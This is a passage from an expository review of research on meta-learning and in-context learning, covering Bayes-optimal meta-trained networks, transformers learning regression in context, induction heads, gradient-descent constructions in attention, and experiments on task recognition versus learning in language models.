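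In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks with known ideal solutions. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like ideal learners. To compare their inner workings, the researchers trained further networks to translate the memory states of the trained networks into those of the ideal learners, and vice versa. The translated states led to outputs close to the original ones. The similarity of the states is weaker evidence, because it was often no greater than for an untrained network. A flexible translator might also do some of the computation itself. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the networks had just memorized a list of responses.

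Only the inner loop is optimal in this sense. The ideal learner in the earlier model of Harlow's experiment was nearly certain of the object rule after two problems, while gradient descent needed thousands of episodes to produce a network that followed it. The argument also assumes that the network has enough memory, that some setting of its weights gives the ideal strategy, and that training finds that setting. Ortega and colleagues call this last assumption "very strong".

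### Tasks outside the training distribution

A strategy that is ideal for one distribution of tasks can be poor for another. Wang and colleagues trained some of their 2016 networks on pairs of levers whose payoff rates always added up to 100%. Compared with networks trained on unrelated levers, these networks did worse on unrelated levers but better on the linked pairs, because in those pairs each result with one lever is also evidence about the other.

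Suppose the left lever gives a reward 40% of the time and the right one 10%. A learner that expects the two rates to add up to 100% will take the left lever's frequent failures as a sign that the right lever is good, and will keep going back to the right one.

An ideal Bayesian with the same training would make the same mistake, because it would give the true situation a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. The network is therefore still Bayesian, but the prior it learned in training is wrong for the task.

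The coin argument determines the best prediction only for histories that occur in the training episodes. For other histories, as Ortega and colleagues point out, the network's prediction depends on how that particular network generalizes.

The learned procedure sometimes generalizes well. Networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on 20 steps still behaved sensibly over 30. Wang and colleagues trained networks on levers that gave rewards 25% and 75% of the time, and these did about as well on 40% and 60% levers as networks trained on those. But training on the harder 40% and 60% levers prepared networks poorly for the easier ones. Ortega and colleagues knew of no adequate theory that would predict which training tasks produce which abilities, so designers largely have to rely on trial and error.

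One response is to solve new tasks by recombining parts learned from old ones. In *Compositional Meta-Learning Through Probabilistic Task Inference*, Bakermans, Tano and colleagues (2025) used tasks that each combined three operations on a list of six numbers. Six small networks learned one operation each, and another network learned which sequences of operations were likely. The system could work out the sequence for a new task from a single episode, without any weight changes, even when the task was four times as long as those in training.

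A standard recurrent network failed even on the training tasks. But unlike Hochreiter's network, it seems not to have received the earlier correct answers, so its failure is weak evidence about recurrent meta-learning. The system's success is limited to new combinations of six operations, and it would presumably fail a task that needed a seventh until it had further training.

### Meta-learning without separate tasks

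In these experiments, researchers chose a distribution of tasks and decided where each episode began. Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can also happen without these choices. A network with a finite number of memory states, reading a single endless stream of data, must eventually start returning to some memory state repeatedly. If the stream is divided at each return, every piece begins with the same memory, as an episode does, but the source of the data may be in a different condition each time, as if the task had changed. Training on the stream then amounts to training on many tasks.

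The argument is limited, because a large network has so many possible memory states that it might almost never return to exactly the same one, and the pieces between returns need not share any useful structure. It still shows that a designer can set up meta-learning without intending to. Ortega and colleagues warn that the designer then can't easily control what the network learns to do, and they list the possible undesirable results among the open problems of AI safety.

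## In-context learning as a learning algorithm inside a transformer

In 2020 a language model seemed to have learned how to learn, though no one had set out to train it to do so. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights that OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token of text. To give it a task, they kept the weights fixed and put worked examples into the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. On a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% without examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a full prompt. With a full prompt, GPT-3 did better than any model fine-tuned to answer the same questions from memory.

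This was surprising because developers normally adapted a model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples. The recurrent networks that mastered Harlow's task had practised fast learning over thousands of episodes, but GPT-3 had not. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, remark that it was unclear what made such learning possible in a model nobody had trained to learn. Brown and colleagues suggested that a passage of text sometimes repeats the same small task. In a list of words with their translations, for instance, a model predicts the next translation better if it picks up the pattern. They called pretraining the outer loop and in-context learning the inner one. Larger models often benefited more from examples.

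The trivia result is weak evidence of learning, though. The examples were other trivia questions, so they could not have taught GPT-3 the answers and probably just showed what form an answer should take. Another of Brown and colleagues' tests depended more on the examples. The model had to remove random symbols from a word, such as turning "m!o.n/k-e.y" back into "monkey". It did better with more examples, and larger models improved more.

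### What would count as a learning algorithm

Any system whose output depends on its context follows some procedure, even if it is only a fixed table like the one for the monkey's choices. To count as a learning algorithm, the procedure should turn examples into a rule that also covers new inputs. It should do so for tasks absent from training, because otherwise the model might be looking up a rule it already has. Researchers should also be able to name the procedure and use it to predict the model's mistakes.

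*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that least squares, an ordinary statistical method, takes a set of examples and returns predictions for new inputs, just as an in-context learner does. People designed least squares, whereas a transformer would have learned its method from training on many prompts.

GPT-3 is hard to test against this standard because nobody can list all the tasks in its training text. Several groups therefore trained small transformers on tasks they could control completely.

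### Transformers trained on functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer on numbers instead of text. For each prompt they drew 20 random weights. Each input was a list of 20 random numbers, and its output was the sum of those numbers after each was multiplied by its weight. The prompt contained a series of inputs with their outputs, then a new input whose output the transformer was trained to predict. Because every prompt had new weights, the transformer had to infer them from the examples.

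With 20 unknown weights, 20 examples are enough to determine the function exactly. Least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples, therefore makes no errors with 20 or more. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Simpler methods, such as averaging the outputs of the most similar examples, did far worse.

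Memorizing the training weights can't explain this result. The transformer was trained on 32 million sets of weights, but there are so many possible combinations of 20 numbers that using the closest set would still have given an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on only 10,000 sets, the closest would have given an error of about 0.5, yet the transformer did about as well as before. Performance also held up reasonably well when they added noise to the examples, or took the examples from one region of the input space and the new input from another.

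Other transformers learned harder classes of function. One learned small neural networks with 100 hidden units, and predicted their outputs about as well as a network of the same design trained on the examples by gradient descent. Another learned decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. With 100 examples, it did better than standard tree-learning methods. It had a somewhat unfair advantage, since it had already trained on many trees of the same kind, while those methods start afresh on each problem.

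Accurate predictions alone don't show how these transformers learned new functions from examples. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where different methods would give different answers. With eight unknown weights and fewer than eight examples, many linear functions fit the examples perfectly. Least squares conventionally picks the one with the smallest weights, and the transformer's predictions were consistently close to that function's.

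Akyürek and colleagues then added noise to the outputs. The best method in that case is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The ideal penalty is

noise variance ÷ variance of the weights across tasks

When the researchers changed these variances, the ridge penalty that best matched the transformer's behavior changed accordingly. We would expect this from the coin argument, since ridge regression with this penalty gives the Bayesian prediction. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) applies the same argument to in-context learning in general.

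The method also depended on the transformer's size. One-layer transformers came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Those with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. So training may produce different algorithms even for one class of task and one kind of network.

Akyürek and colleagues trained separate networks, called probes, to read quantities from a transformer's internal activity and so look for the steps of the calculation. A probe could recover the sum of each input multiplied by its output from around layer 7, and the estimated weights from around layer 12. Regression methods also compute them in this order. The probes recovered much less from a control transformer whose task never changed. These results suggest that the transformer carries out a similar calculation, but a probe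 can show only that information is present, not that the transformer uses it to predict.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, found that one transformer can adapt its method to the examples it is given. They trained it on linear functions with either low (0.1) or high (0.5) noise, without indicating which. The best ridge penalty differs between the two noise levels, but the transformer came close to the best possible accuracy on both. Transformers trained on a single noise level did well only on that level.

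Bai and colleagues also proved that a transformer could select a method by trying several on some of the examples and keeping the one that best predicts the rest. It could also choose between different tasks, such as predicting a number and predicting a category, by checking simple statistics of the data. Their proofs use a modified form of attention and don't show that trained transformers select a method in these ways. A transformer could also be accurate at both noise levels by averaging two predictions, weighted by how likely each noise level is, instead of choosing one.

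### Induction heads

Language models also contain a much simpler mechanism for using their context. An attention head is one of the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues described "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later "the cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

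The mechanism needs two layers. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. A head in the second layer then attends to positions where that record matches the current token, and copies the token there. If a prompt lists "funnel: raisin, cube: nothing, funnel:", an induction head can supply "raisin" even if funnels and raisins never appeared together in the training data.

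This is learning in a limited sense. The association is new and the procedure has a name, but exact copying produces no rule for new inputs. Copying would fail in Garg and colleagues' experiment because the new input is not among the examples. Olsson and colleagues argued that in large models, induction heads also contribute to more general in-context learning. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), they gave six lines of evidence, one being that the heads form at the point in training when in-context learning suddenly improves.

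Removing induction heads gives better evidence of their role than correlation does, because two things that appear together may have a common cause. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test with made-up token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference, so the models relied on induction heads in particular for these sequences.

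Induction heads may not be the main mechanism for other tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes them from function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples illustrate. In the models studied, the two kinds of head were distinct but correlated. Removing induction heads may therefore also disrupt part of the function-vector mechanism.

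To help explain why induction heads form, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyzed a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that training moves the weights in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these account for the induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length requires about four times as much training.

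### One step of gradient descent in one layer of attention

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that attention can do more than copy. With suitable weights, one layer of a simplified kind of attention makes exactly the prediction that one step of gradient descent would lead to.

Suppose the prompt contains examples (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), and a linear model tries to predict each *y*ᵢ as *w*·*x*ᵢ. Its loss is

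½ Σ (*w*·*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

and the slope of the loss with respect to *w* is

Σ (*w*·*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ

If *w* starts at zero, the slope is −Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. One step of gradient descent with step size η moves *w* the opposite way, to η Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. The prediction for a new input *x* is then

η Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ·*x*)

This is also a formula for attention. An attention head multiplies a "query" from the current position by a "key" from each earlier position, and the resulting score determines how much of the "value" at that position goes into the output. If the query is *x*, the keys are *x*ᵢ, the values are *y*ᵢ and the layer multiplies its output by η, then linear attention, which uses the raw scores, gives η Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ·*x*). Standard attention first applies softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one.

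Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and η = 0.1. The first example contributes 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 and the second 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, so the prediction is 0.1 × 30 = 3.0. The examples follow the rule *y* = 2*x*, so the true value is 6, and one step gets halfway there. (Von Oswald and colleagues divide the loss by the number of examples, so this corresponds to a step size of 0.2 in their formula.)

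A second layer can take the second step without storing *w* anywhere, because the first layer also subtracts what the new *w* would predict from each example's output. After one step *w* is 1, so the examples become (1, 1) and (2, 2). The second layer applies the same formula to these and gets 0.1 × (3 + 12) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5.

| Layers | *w* | Outputs still to explain | Prediction for 3 |
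|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

A construction like this proves only that suitable weights exist, but von Oswald and colleagues also showed that training can find them. They trained a single layer of linear attention on random linear functions with ten inputs. Its predictions almost perfectly matched those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a correction for scale, its weights also almost perfectly matched the constructed ones, and a layer with weights halfway between the two performed just as well. The trained layer also erred in the same way as gradient descent on inputs larger than those in training. This is about as close as anyone has come to identifying a learned learning algorithm inside a network. Von Oswald and colleagues described the layer's algorithm as mesa-optimization,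 a term for optimization that arises within a trained system.

Transformers with several linear layers did better than plain gradient descent. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues had to use an improved version that also transforms the inputs at every step. The match was worse in an experiment with softmax attention.

The construction also assumes that each input and its output share the same position, whereas in ordinary text they come one after the other. When the researchers separated them, a two-layer transformer learned to join each pair in its first layer and then take a gradient step in its second. Joining the pairs resembles the first stage of an induction head, so the two mechanisms may be related.

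### How good the learned methods can be

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) states that for one layer of linear attention, the simplest case, training can produce nothing better than a step of gradient descent. In a related result summarized in *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved that the best such layer takes a preconditioned step, which moves further in some directions than in others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if training inputs usually vary much more in one direction than in another, a step that allows for this will reach the answer sooner on a typical prompt. The transformer's method is therefore gradient descent adapted to its training tasks.

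Magen and Vardi (2025, *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*) calculated how far in-context learning can reduce the number of examples a new task requires. In their tasks, the learner has to separate two clouds of points with opposite centers. Each point is a list of *d* numbers, but across all the tasks the centers vary in only *k* directions. A learner that sees only the new task needs a number of examples proportional to *d*. They proved that a simplified linear transformer, after training on enough tasks, needs a number roughly proportional to *k*. No learner could do much better, even if it knew the *k* directions in advance. If *d* is 1,000 and *k* is 10, the trained transformer could need about a hundredth as many examples. This is a precise version of what Harlow's monkeys gained from practice, although Magen and Vardi fixed many of the transformer's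 weights by hand to make the proof possible.

In-context learning could also use methods other than gradient descent. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) studies state-space models, which carry a running summary of the sequence much as recurrent networks do. It proves that training on many tasks moves their predictions toward the Bayesian prediction, and describes a family of tasks on which they outperform a transformer that works by fitting the examples. But the proof assumes that transformers work this way, so it doesn't show that a real transformer would do worse.

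### Whether language models do the same

Researchers trained all these transformers on the same narrow class of tasks they then used to test them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that such experiments can't show what happens in a language model, which learns from ordinary text. They accept that some transformers can carry out gradient descent but see little evidence that language models do. Some of their objections are much stronger than others.

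One objection is that two of the matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction are far sparser than the real matrices in LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. At that model's size, the constructed matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros. But as von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out, only certain products of their matrices have to match, so many other weights would do the same calculation. Another model's weights kept changing during training while its in-context learning stayed about equally good, but for the same reason, this isn't decisive.

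Shen and colleagues also object that the construction uses linear attention. In the small example, a standard head with the same keys, queries and values would give the two examples shares of about 5% and 95% and predict 3.9. Because it averages the values, it could never predict more than 4, so it behaves more like a method that looks for the most similar example. Other parts of a transformer may make up for this. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the simple product of two inputs with another measure of their similarity. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that in-context learning behaves like both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbor method. It also cites evidence from 2024 that transformers use methods that take account of how the slope changes and are faster than gradient descent. The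 standard design thus neither rules out gradient descent nor particularly favors it.

Changing the order of the examples seems to be a cleaner test of whether in-context learning works by gradient descent. A step of gradient descent on a batch of examples adds up their contributions, so the order can't matter. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news articles labeled by topic, in ten different orders, and its predictions changed substantially. The predictions of a model fine-tuned on the examples changed less, even with versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time.

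This rules out the exact construction but not every form of gradient descent. In a language model, each position can use only earlier ones, so the first example can't be adjusted based on the second. Suppose the second example in the calculation above were (2, 6) instead of (2, 4). Two layers with this restriction would predict 6.66 with the examples in one order and 6.54 in the other. Gradient descent inside a language model would therefore also depend on the order of the examples, though perhaps less strongly than LLaMA-7B does.

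Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples. The two had different effects on which tokens the model gave high probability, and prompting usually gave more accurate answers. This is good evidence against Dai and colleagues' claim that in-context learning amounts to implicit fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' proposal, in which gradient descent adjusts a small temporary model within the network's activity. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning only one matrix in one layer, but they acknowledge that they could not search for the right part of the network.

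The objection about training remains the strongest. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Small transformers have learned learning algorithms, and researchers can identify the algorithm in the simplest case. For language models trained on text, induction heads are the best-supported mechanism proposed so far, and gradient descent is still a hypothesis. The models in the removal experiments and in Shen and colleagues' tests were small by the standards of 2026, so larger ones may work differently.

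When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on eight news articles, it identified the topic of new ones 42% of the time. Fine-tuning on 512 articles raised this to 69%, roughly what prompting achieved with far fewer. Shen and colleagues suspect that the examples in a prompt mainly help the model recognize a task for which it already has the knowledge, rather than teach it to sort news.

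## Learning a new task or recognising an old one

Shen and colleagues may be right that a language model does not need to be taught how to sort news, because its training text presumably contained a lot of news, much of it under headings such as "Sports" or "Business". On this account, the examples in a prompt show the model which task to do, out of those it can already do, and it learns nothing from them about how to do it. Researchers call this task inference or task recognition.

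### Choosing among known concepts

Xie and colleagues gave the account its mathematical form. They start from the observation that a document usually follows one pattern throughout. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. They call such a hidden pattern a concept. To predict text well, a model has to work out from the first sentences which concept a document follows, and a prompt can set off the same process. If it lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", the examples point to the biography concept, which makes "Polish" the likeliest next word. In symbols,

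P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(concept | prompt) × P(output | concept, prompt)

This is the bag-of-coins formula with concepts in place of coins. Suppose each example is twice as probable under the biography concept as under its only rival. The odds in favour of the biography concept then double with every example, so ten examples raise them by a factor of 1,024. At that point only the biography term in the sum matters, so the model has in effect selected that concept.

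Prompts differ from ordinary text, however, because they string separate examples together. A biography would rarely go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and every such jump adds misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples the predictions still become as accurate as possible, as long as each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text between jumps. The proof also assumes that the right concept is one of those behind the training text, so it doesn't cover new tasks.

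To test the theory, they generated 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts, about 10 million tokens, and trained small networks on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In one setting with 64 examples, transformers with four, 12 and 16 layers got 60%, 81% and 85% right, although the 12-layer and 16-layer models predicted ordinary documents equally well. An LSTM got 96%, so this kind of in-context learning doesn't require attention.

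When the training documents came from a single concept, examples in the prompt no longer helped. In-context learning also failed when the prompts followed concepts that were absent from training. The account predicts this failure, but the failure is weak evidence about language models because a network trained on only five concepts is unlikely to learn how to handle new ones.

### A slope that was not in training

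A simple case shows how task inference differs from learning. Suppose that training contained only two tasks, *y* = *x* and *y* = 2*x*, both with some noise, and that the prompt now gives examples of *y* = 5*x*. A recognizer considers only the slopes it knows, and weights each slope *w* by how well it fits the examples:

weight of *w* ∝ exp(−sum of squared errors ÷ (2 × noise variance))

For the example (1, 5), slope 1 is off by 4 and slope 2 by 3. With a noise variance of 1, the weights are e^−8 and e^−4.5, so slope 2 is about 33 times as likely and the weighted average of the two slopes is 1.97. A regression learner instead calculates a slope from the examples. With ridge regression and a penalty of 1, its estimate after *n* copies of this example is 5*n* ÷ (*n* + 1).

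| Examples seen | Recognizer's slope | Regression learner's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.97 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| 99 | 2.00 | 4.95 |

The recognizer settles on 2 and treats the rest as noise, however many examples it gets.

Both methods follow Bayes's rule. The recognizer's prior allows only the slopes 1 and 2, while the regression learner's prior is a bell curve over all slopes. Showing that in-context learning is Bayesian therefore does not establish which method a network uses. No network can store an infinite list of slopes, so a network that does regression has to calculate the slope, even though regression can be described as recognizing a slope from such a list. A procedure that calculates slopes absent from training is a learning algorithm in the sense of the previous section.

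### How many tasks are enough

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this contrast experimentally in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a list of eight weights, and each prompt held up to 16 noisy examples. Before training, the researchers drew a fixed set of tasks at random. They then trained a transformer on sequences that each had new inputs and new noise, but whose task weights always came from that set. Afterwards they compared its predictions with those of ridge regression and of a recognizer given exactly the tasks in the set.

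With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the recognizer, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it increasingly outperformed the recognizer on new tasks, and with tens of thousands it came close to ridge regression.

When the training set had fewer tasks than a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), further training on the same tasks made the transformer more like the recognizer. Above the threshold, it made the transformer more like ridge regression. This is surprising because the transformer was trained only to do well on the tasks in the set, where the recognizer would have had a lower loss.

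At the threshold, the recognizer still did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the training tasks still left gaps where no known task was close enough. Raventós and colleagues also tried tasks halfway between two training tasks. A transformer trained on 32 tasks did no better on these than the recognizer, while one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression. The threshold also rose only in proportion to the number of weights per task, from about 2¹⁵ tasks for 16 weights to about 2¹⁶ for 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to fill the space grows exponentially with the number of weights.

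Variety matters for monkeys too, though perhaps for a different reason than in transformers. Riopelle's monkeys with six pairs of objects resemble a transformer trained on few tasks, since they knew the old answers but were little better at learning new pairs. His later monkeys formed a learning set with only four objects, probably because their old answers had become useless. For a transformer trained on many tasks, the old tasks stayed useful, but there were too many to store efficiently.

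### What decides which method a network learns

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a tradeoff between fit and simplicity. They studied regression, a classification task, and a task in which the network predicts the next ball from an urn after seeing earlier ones. In all three, a transformer's predictions were close to a weighted average of a "memorizing" predictor, which is the recognizer, and a "generalizing" one, which is the regression learner or its equivalent. The weights depend on

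log odds of memorizing = γ × *N*^(1−α) × Δ*L* − Δ*C*

Here *N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much better the memorizing predictor fits the training tasks, and Δ*C* is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constants γ and α describe how fast training accumulates evidence. The memorizing predictor stores every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks, while the formula for ridge regression stays the same.

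Early in training, *N* is small and the transformer uses the simpler method, which can solve new tasks. If there are few training tasks, the memorizing predictor's better fit soon outweighs its complexity. A transformer can therefore learn to solve new tasks and then lose that ability with further training. Earlier researchers had observed this pattern and called it transient generalization.

The equation has three free constants, one of them inside Δ*C*. With these fitted to a sample of the training runs, it accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' regression predictions on average. This strongly supports the tradeoff, at least in small transformers on tasks where two methods account for nearly all of their behaviour. The measure of complexity is rougher because it is the compressed size of a method's code and data.

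Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when there are very many tasks. In the urn task, the Wurgaft group's transformers kept moving slowly toward memorizing even then, so the threshold may depend partly on how long researchers train the networks. But the time until memorizing takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, and could become infinite once the two methods give nearly the same predictions. Both groups found that larger networks, within limits, tend more toward memorizing.

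A network can identify a task correctly and still perform it badly. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) forced transformers to compress the examples into a short summary before making a prediction for a new input. The summaries contained the right information about the task, such as the weights in a regression problem. Yet on regression inputs three times as spread out as those in training, these transformers did no better than ordinary ones. They did much better when the researchers supplied the correct formula for using the summary. So a wrong answer to a new prompt is poor evidence that a model has failed to infer the task.

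### Random, reversed and meaningless labels

Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a language model's training text, so researchers change the examples in the prompt instead. Suppose that the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. The two accounts predict different results when the labels are wrong or arbitrary:

| Labels in the prompt | A model that only infers the task | A model that learns the pairing |
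|---|---|---|
| Random | Stays accurate | Falls toward chance |
| Reversed | Stays accurate | Falls below chance |
| Meaningless, such as "foo" and "bar" | Is at chance | Stays accurate |

The best evidence for task inference in language models comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). Sewon Min and colleagues found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy depended much more on whether the prompt showed the possible labels, the right kind of text and the format. Random labels can't teach a model which reviews are positive, for example, so the models must already have been able to tell.

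Larger models gave a different result. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class. The accuracy of one large OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Following the reversed labels perfectly would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the model mostly followed them. The original GPT-3 models fell no further than about chance. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights scored at about chance, while the 540-billion-weight model scored well above it.

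Fine-tuning on instructions made the PaLM models better at learning meaningless labels but worse at following reversed ones. With reversed labels, the fine-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance, whereas an ordinary PaLM model went as low as 31%. Fine-tuning thus seems to strengthen both the ability to learn a pairing and reliance on the labels' usual meanings.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured the two abilities separately on 16 datasets. They measured task inference by using random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They also changed which number stood for which class from prompt to prompt, because the models tended to associate 0 with "negative". Accuracy with random labels was above chance even for models with 350 million weights, but hardly improved with size or more examples.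 Accuracy with the substitute labels improved with both. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with the correct words. Pan and colleagues point out that most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights and 16 examples, which may be why they saw so little learning.

These experiments leave it unclear how much the models learn. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones needs to learn only which kind is labelled 0, a single fact like the location of the monkey's raisin. The same is true when the labels are reversed. Pan and colleagues concede that the model may map the arbitrary labels back to concepts from pretraining, which could be called an advanced form of task recognition. But Wei and colleagues found that the largest models could also perform linear classification with arbitrary labels. This is harder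 to explain as recognition, because the rule is a set of numerical weights rather than a familiar distinction such as good and bad.

The same model can probably both learn new tasks and recognise old ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that these two abilities compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

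Among these models, the larger ones tended to learn more from the examples, while among the small transformers, the larger ones tended to memorize more. Both results may hold if ordinary text contains far more tasks than even a large model can store, but that is a guess. The models in the label experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact sizes at which these abilities appeared are a poor guide to current models.

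### Whether the predictions obey Bayes

If in-context learning is Bayesian inference over tasks, a model's predictions must be consistent with one another. The bag of coins shows how. After one head, the learner gives the next toss an 82% chance of heads. It can also predict the toss after that by first imagining the next one. If it imagines heads, its prediction rises to 89%, and if it imagines tails, the prediction falls to 50%. The average is

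0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.82

Imagined tosses contain no new information, so they should not change the prediction on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models up to GPT-4 learn in context in a Bayesian way. They gave the models 50 simulated coin tosses and had them generate more. Over the next 25 tosses, most models stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 tosses, the models drifted out of that range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

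Failures over long runs are weaker evidence than failures over short ones, as the researchers recognize, because a model that strays from Bayes's rule on just 1% of steps has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100.

The test also assumes that the order of the data is irrelevant. This is true of coin tosses but not of ordinary text, and in Xie and colleagues' theory the concepts generate text in which order matters. A model could follow Xie and colleagues' formula exactly and still fail the test. Falck and colleagues have therefore refuted a narrower claim, that these models treat examples the way a Bayesian would if they knew the order was irrelevant. Their result also doesn't favor learning over task inference, since the recognizer and the regression learner in the slope example would both pass.

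### The dispute over the word "learning"

Textbooks often describe in-context learning both as learning and as the activation of existing knowledge. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents it as learning that occurs while a model is in use, and then as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an exciting new type of learning, but explains that the examples activate the correct part of what the model's weights already represent. Each description is right in some cases, but a model that merely recognises a task from pretraining fits only the second.

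One reason not to say that a model learns from its context is that its weights don't change. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) weaken this objection. They show that, in a transformer block, adding a context has exactly the same effect as leaving it out and making a small change to certain weights. They also hold that models can learn patterns absent from training. But the equivalence applies to any context, including one that merely identifies a known task, so it can't show that a model has learned something new.

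Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, defend the word "learning" and apply it much more broadly. They count any use of earlier context that improves later predictions as in-context learning, if the model acquired it by training on many sequences. This includes following instructions, playing a role, continuing a series of measurements, and even working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big".

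They acknowledge that such a broad definition may seem to make the term meaningless. They reply that a model which receives a truly new definition and uses it to answer later questions has learned something, and that simpler uses of context differ from this only in degree. This is convincing for new definitions but less so for the trophy, where the model only needs to connect a pronoun to one of two nouns. More usefully, they propose asking how far the result generalizes: whether a model can learn something new, whether it can do so from instructions as well as examples, and whether it can apply what it learned in a different way. For instance, a model that has inferred a rule from whole numbers might be able to apply it to fractions or write it as a computer program.

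Medin's view that practised monkeys learn what to expect, rather than how to learn, anticipated much of this dispute. The task-inference account similarly holds that pretraining supplies the expectations and the prompt shows which of them apply. But Medin's monkey also has to attach its expectation of food to a funnel it has never seen, just as a language model has to attach a known category to the label "foo". The monkey has little else to learn, because either the funnel or the cube on the tray must be correct, and there is no third possible answer comparable to slope 5.

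## Which of Bateson's levels a language model reaches

Bateson thought the question to ask about a machine was "what level or order of learning" it achieves, not whether it can learn. Several answers are defensible for language models, and people who give different ones may agree on every fact about how the models work.

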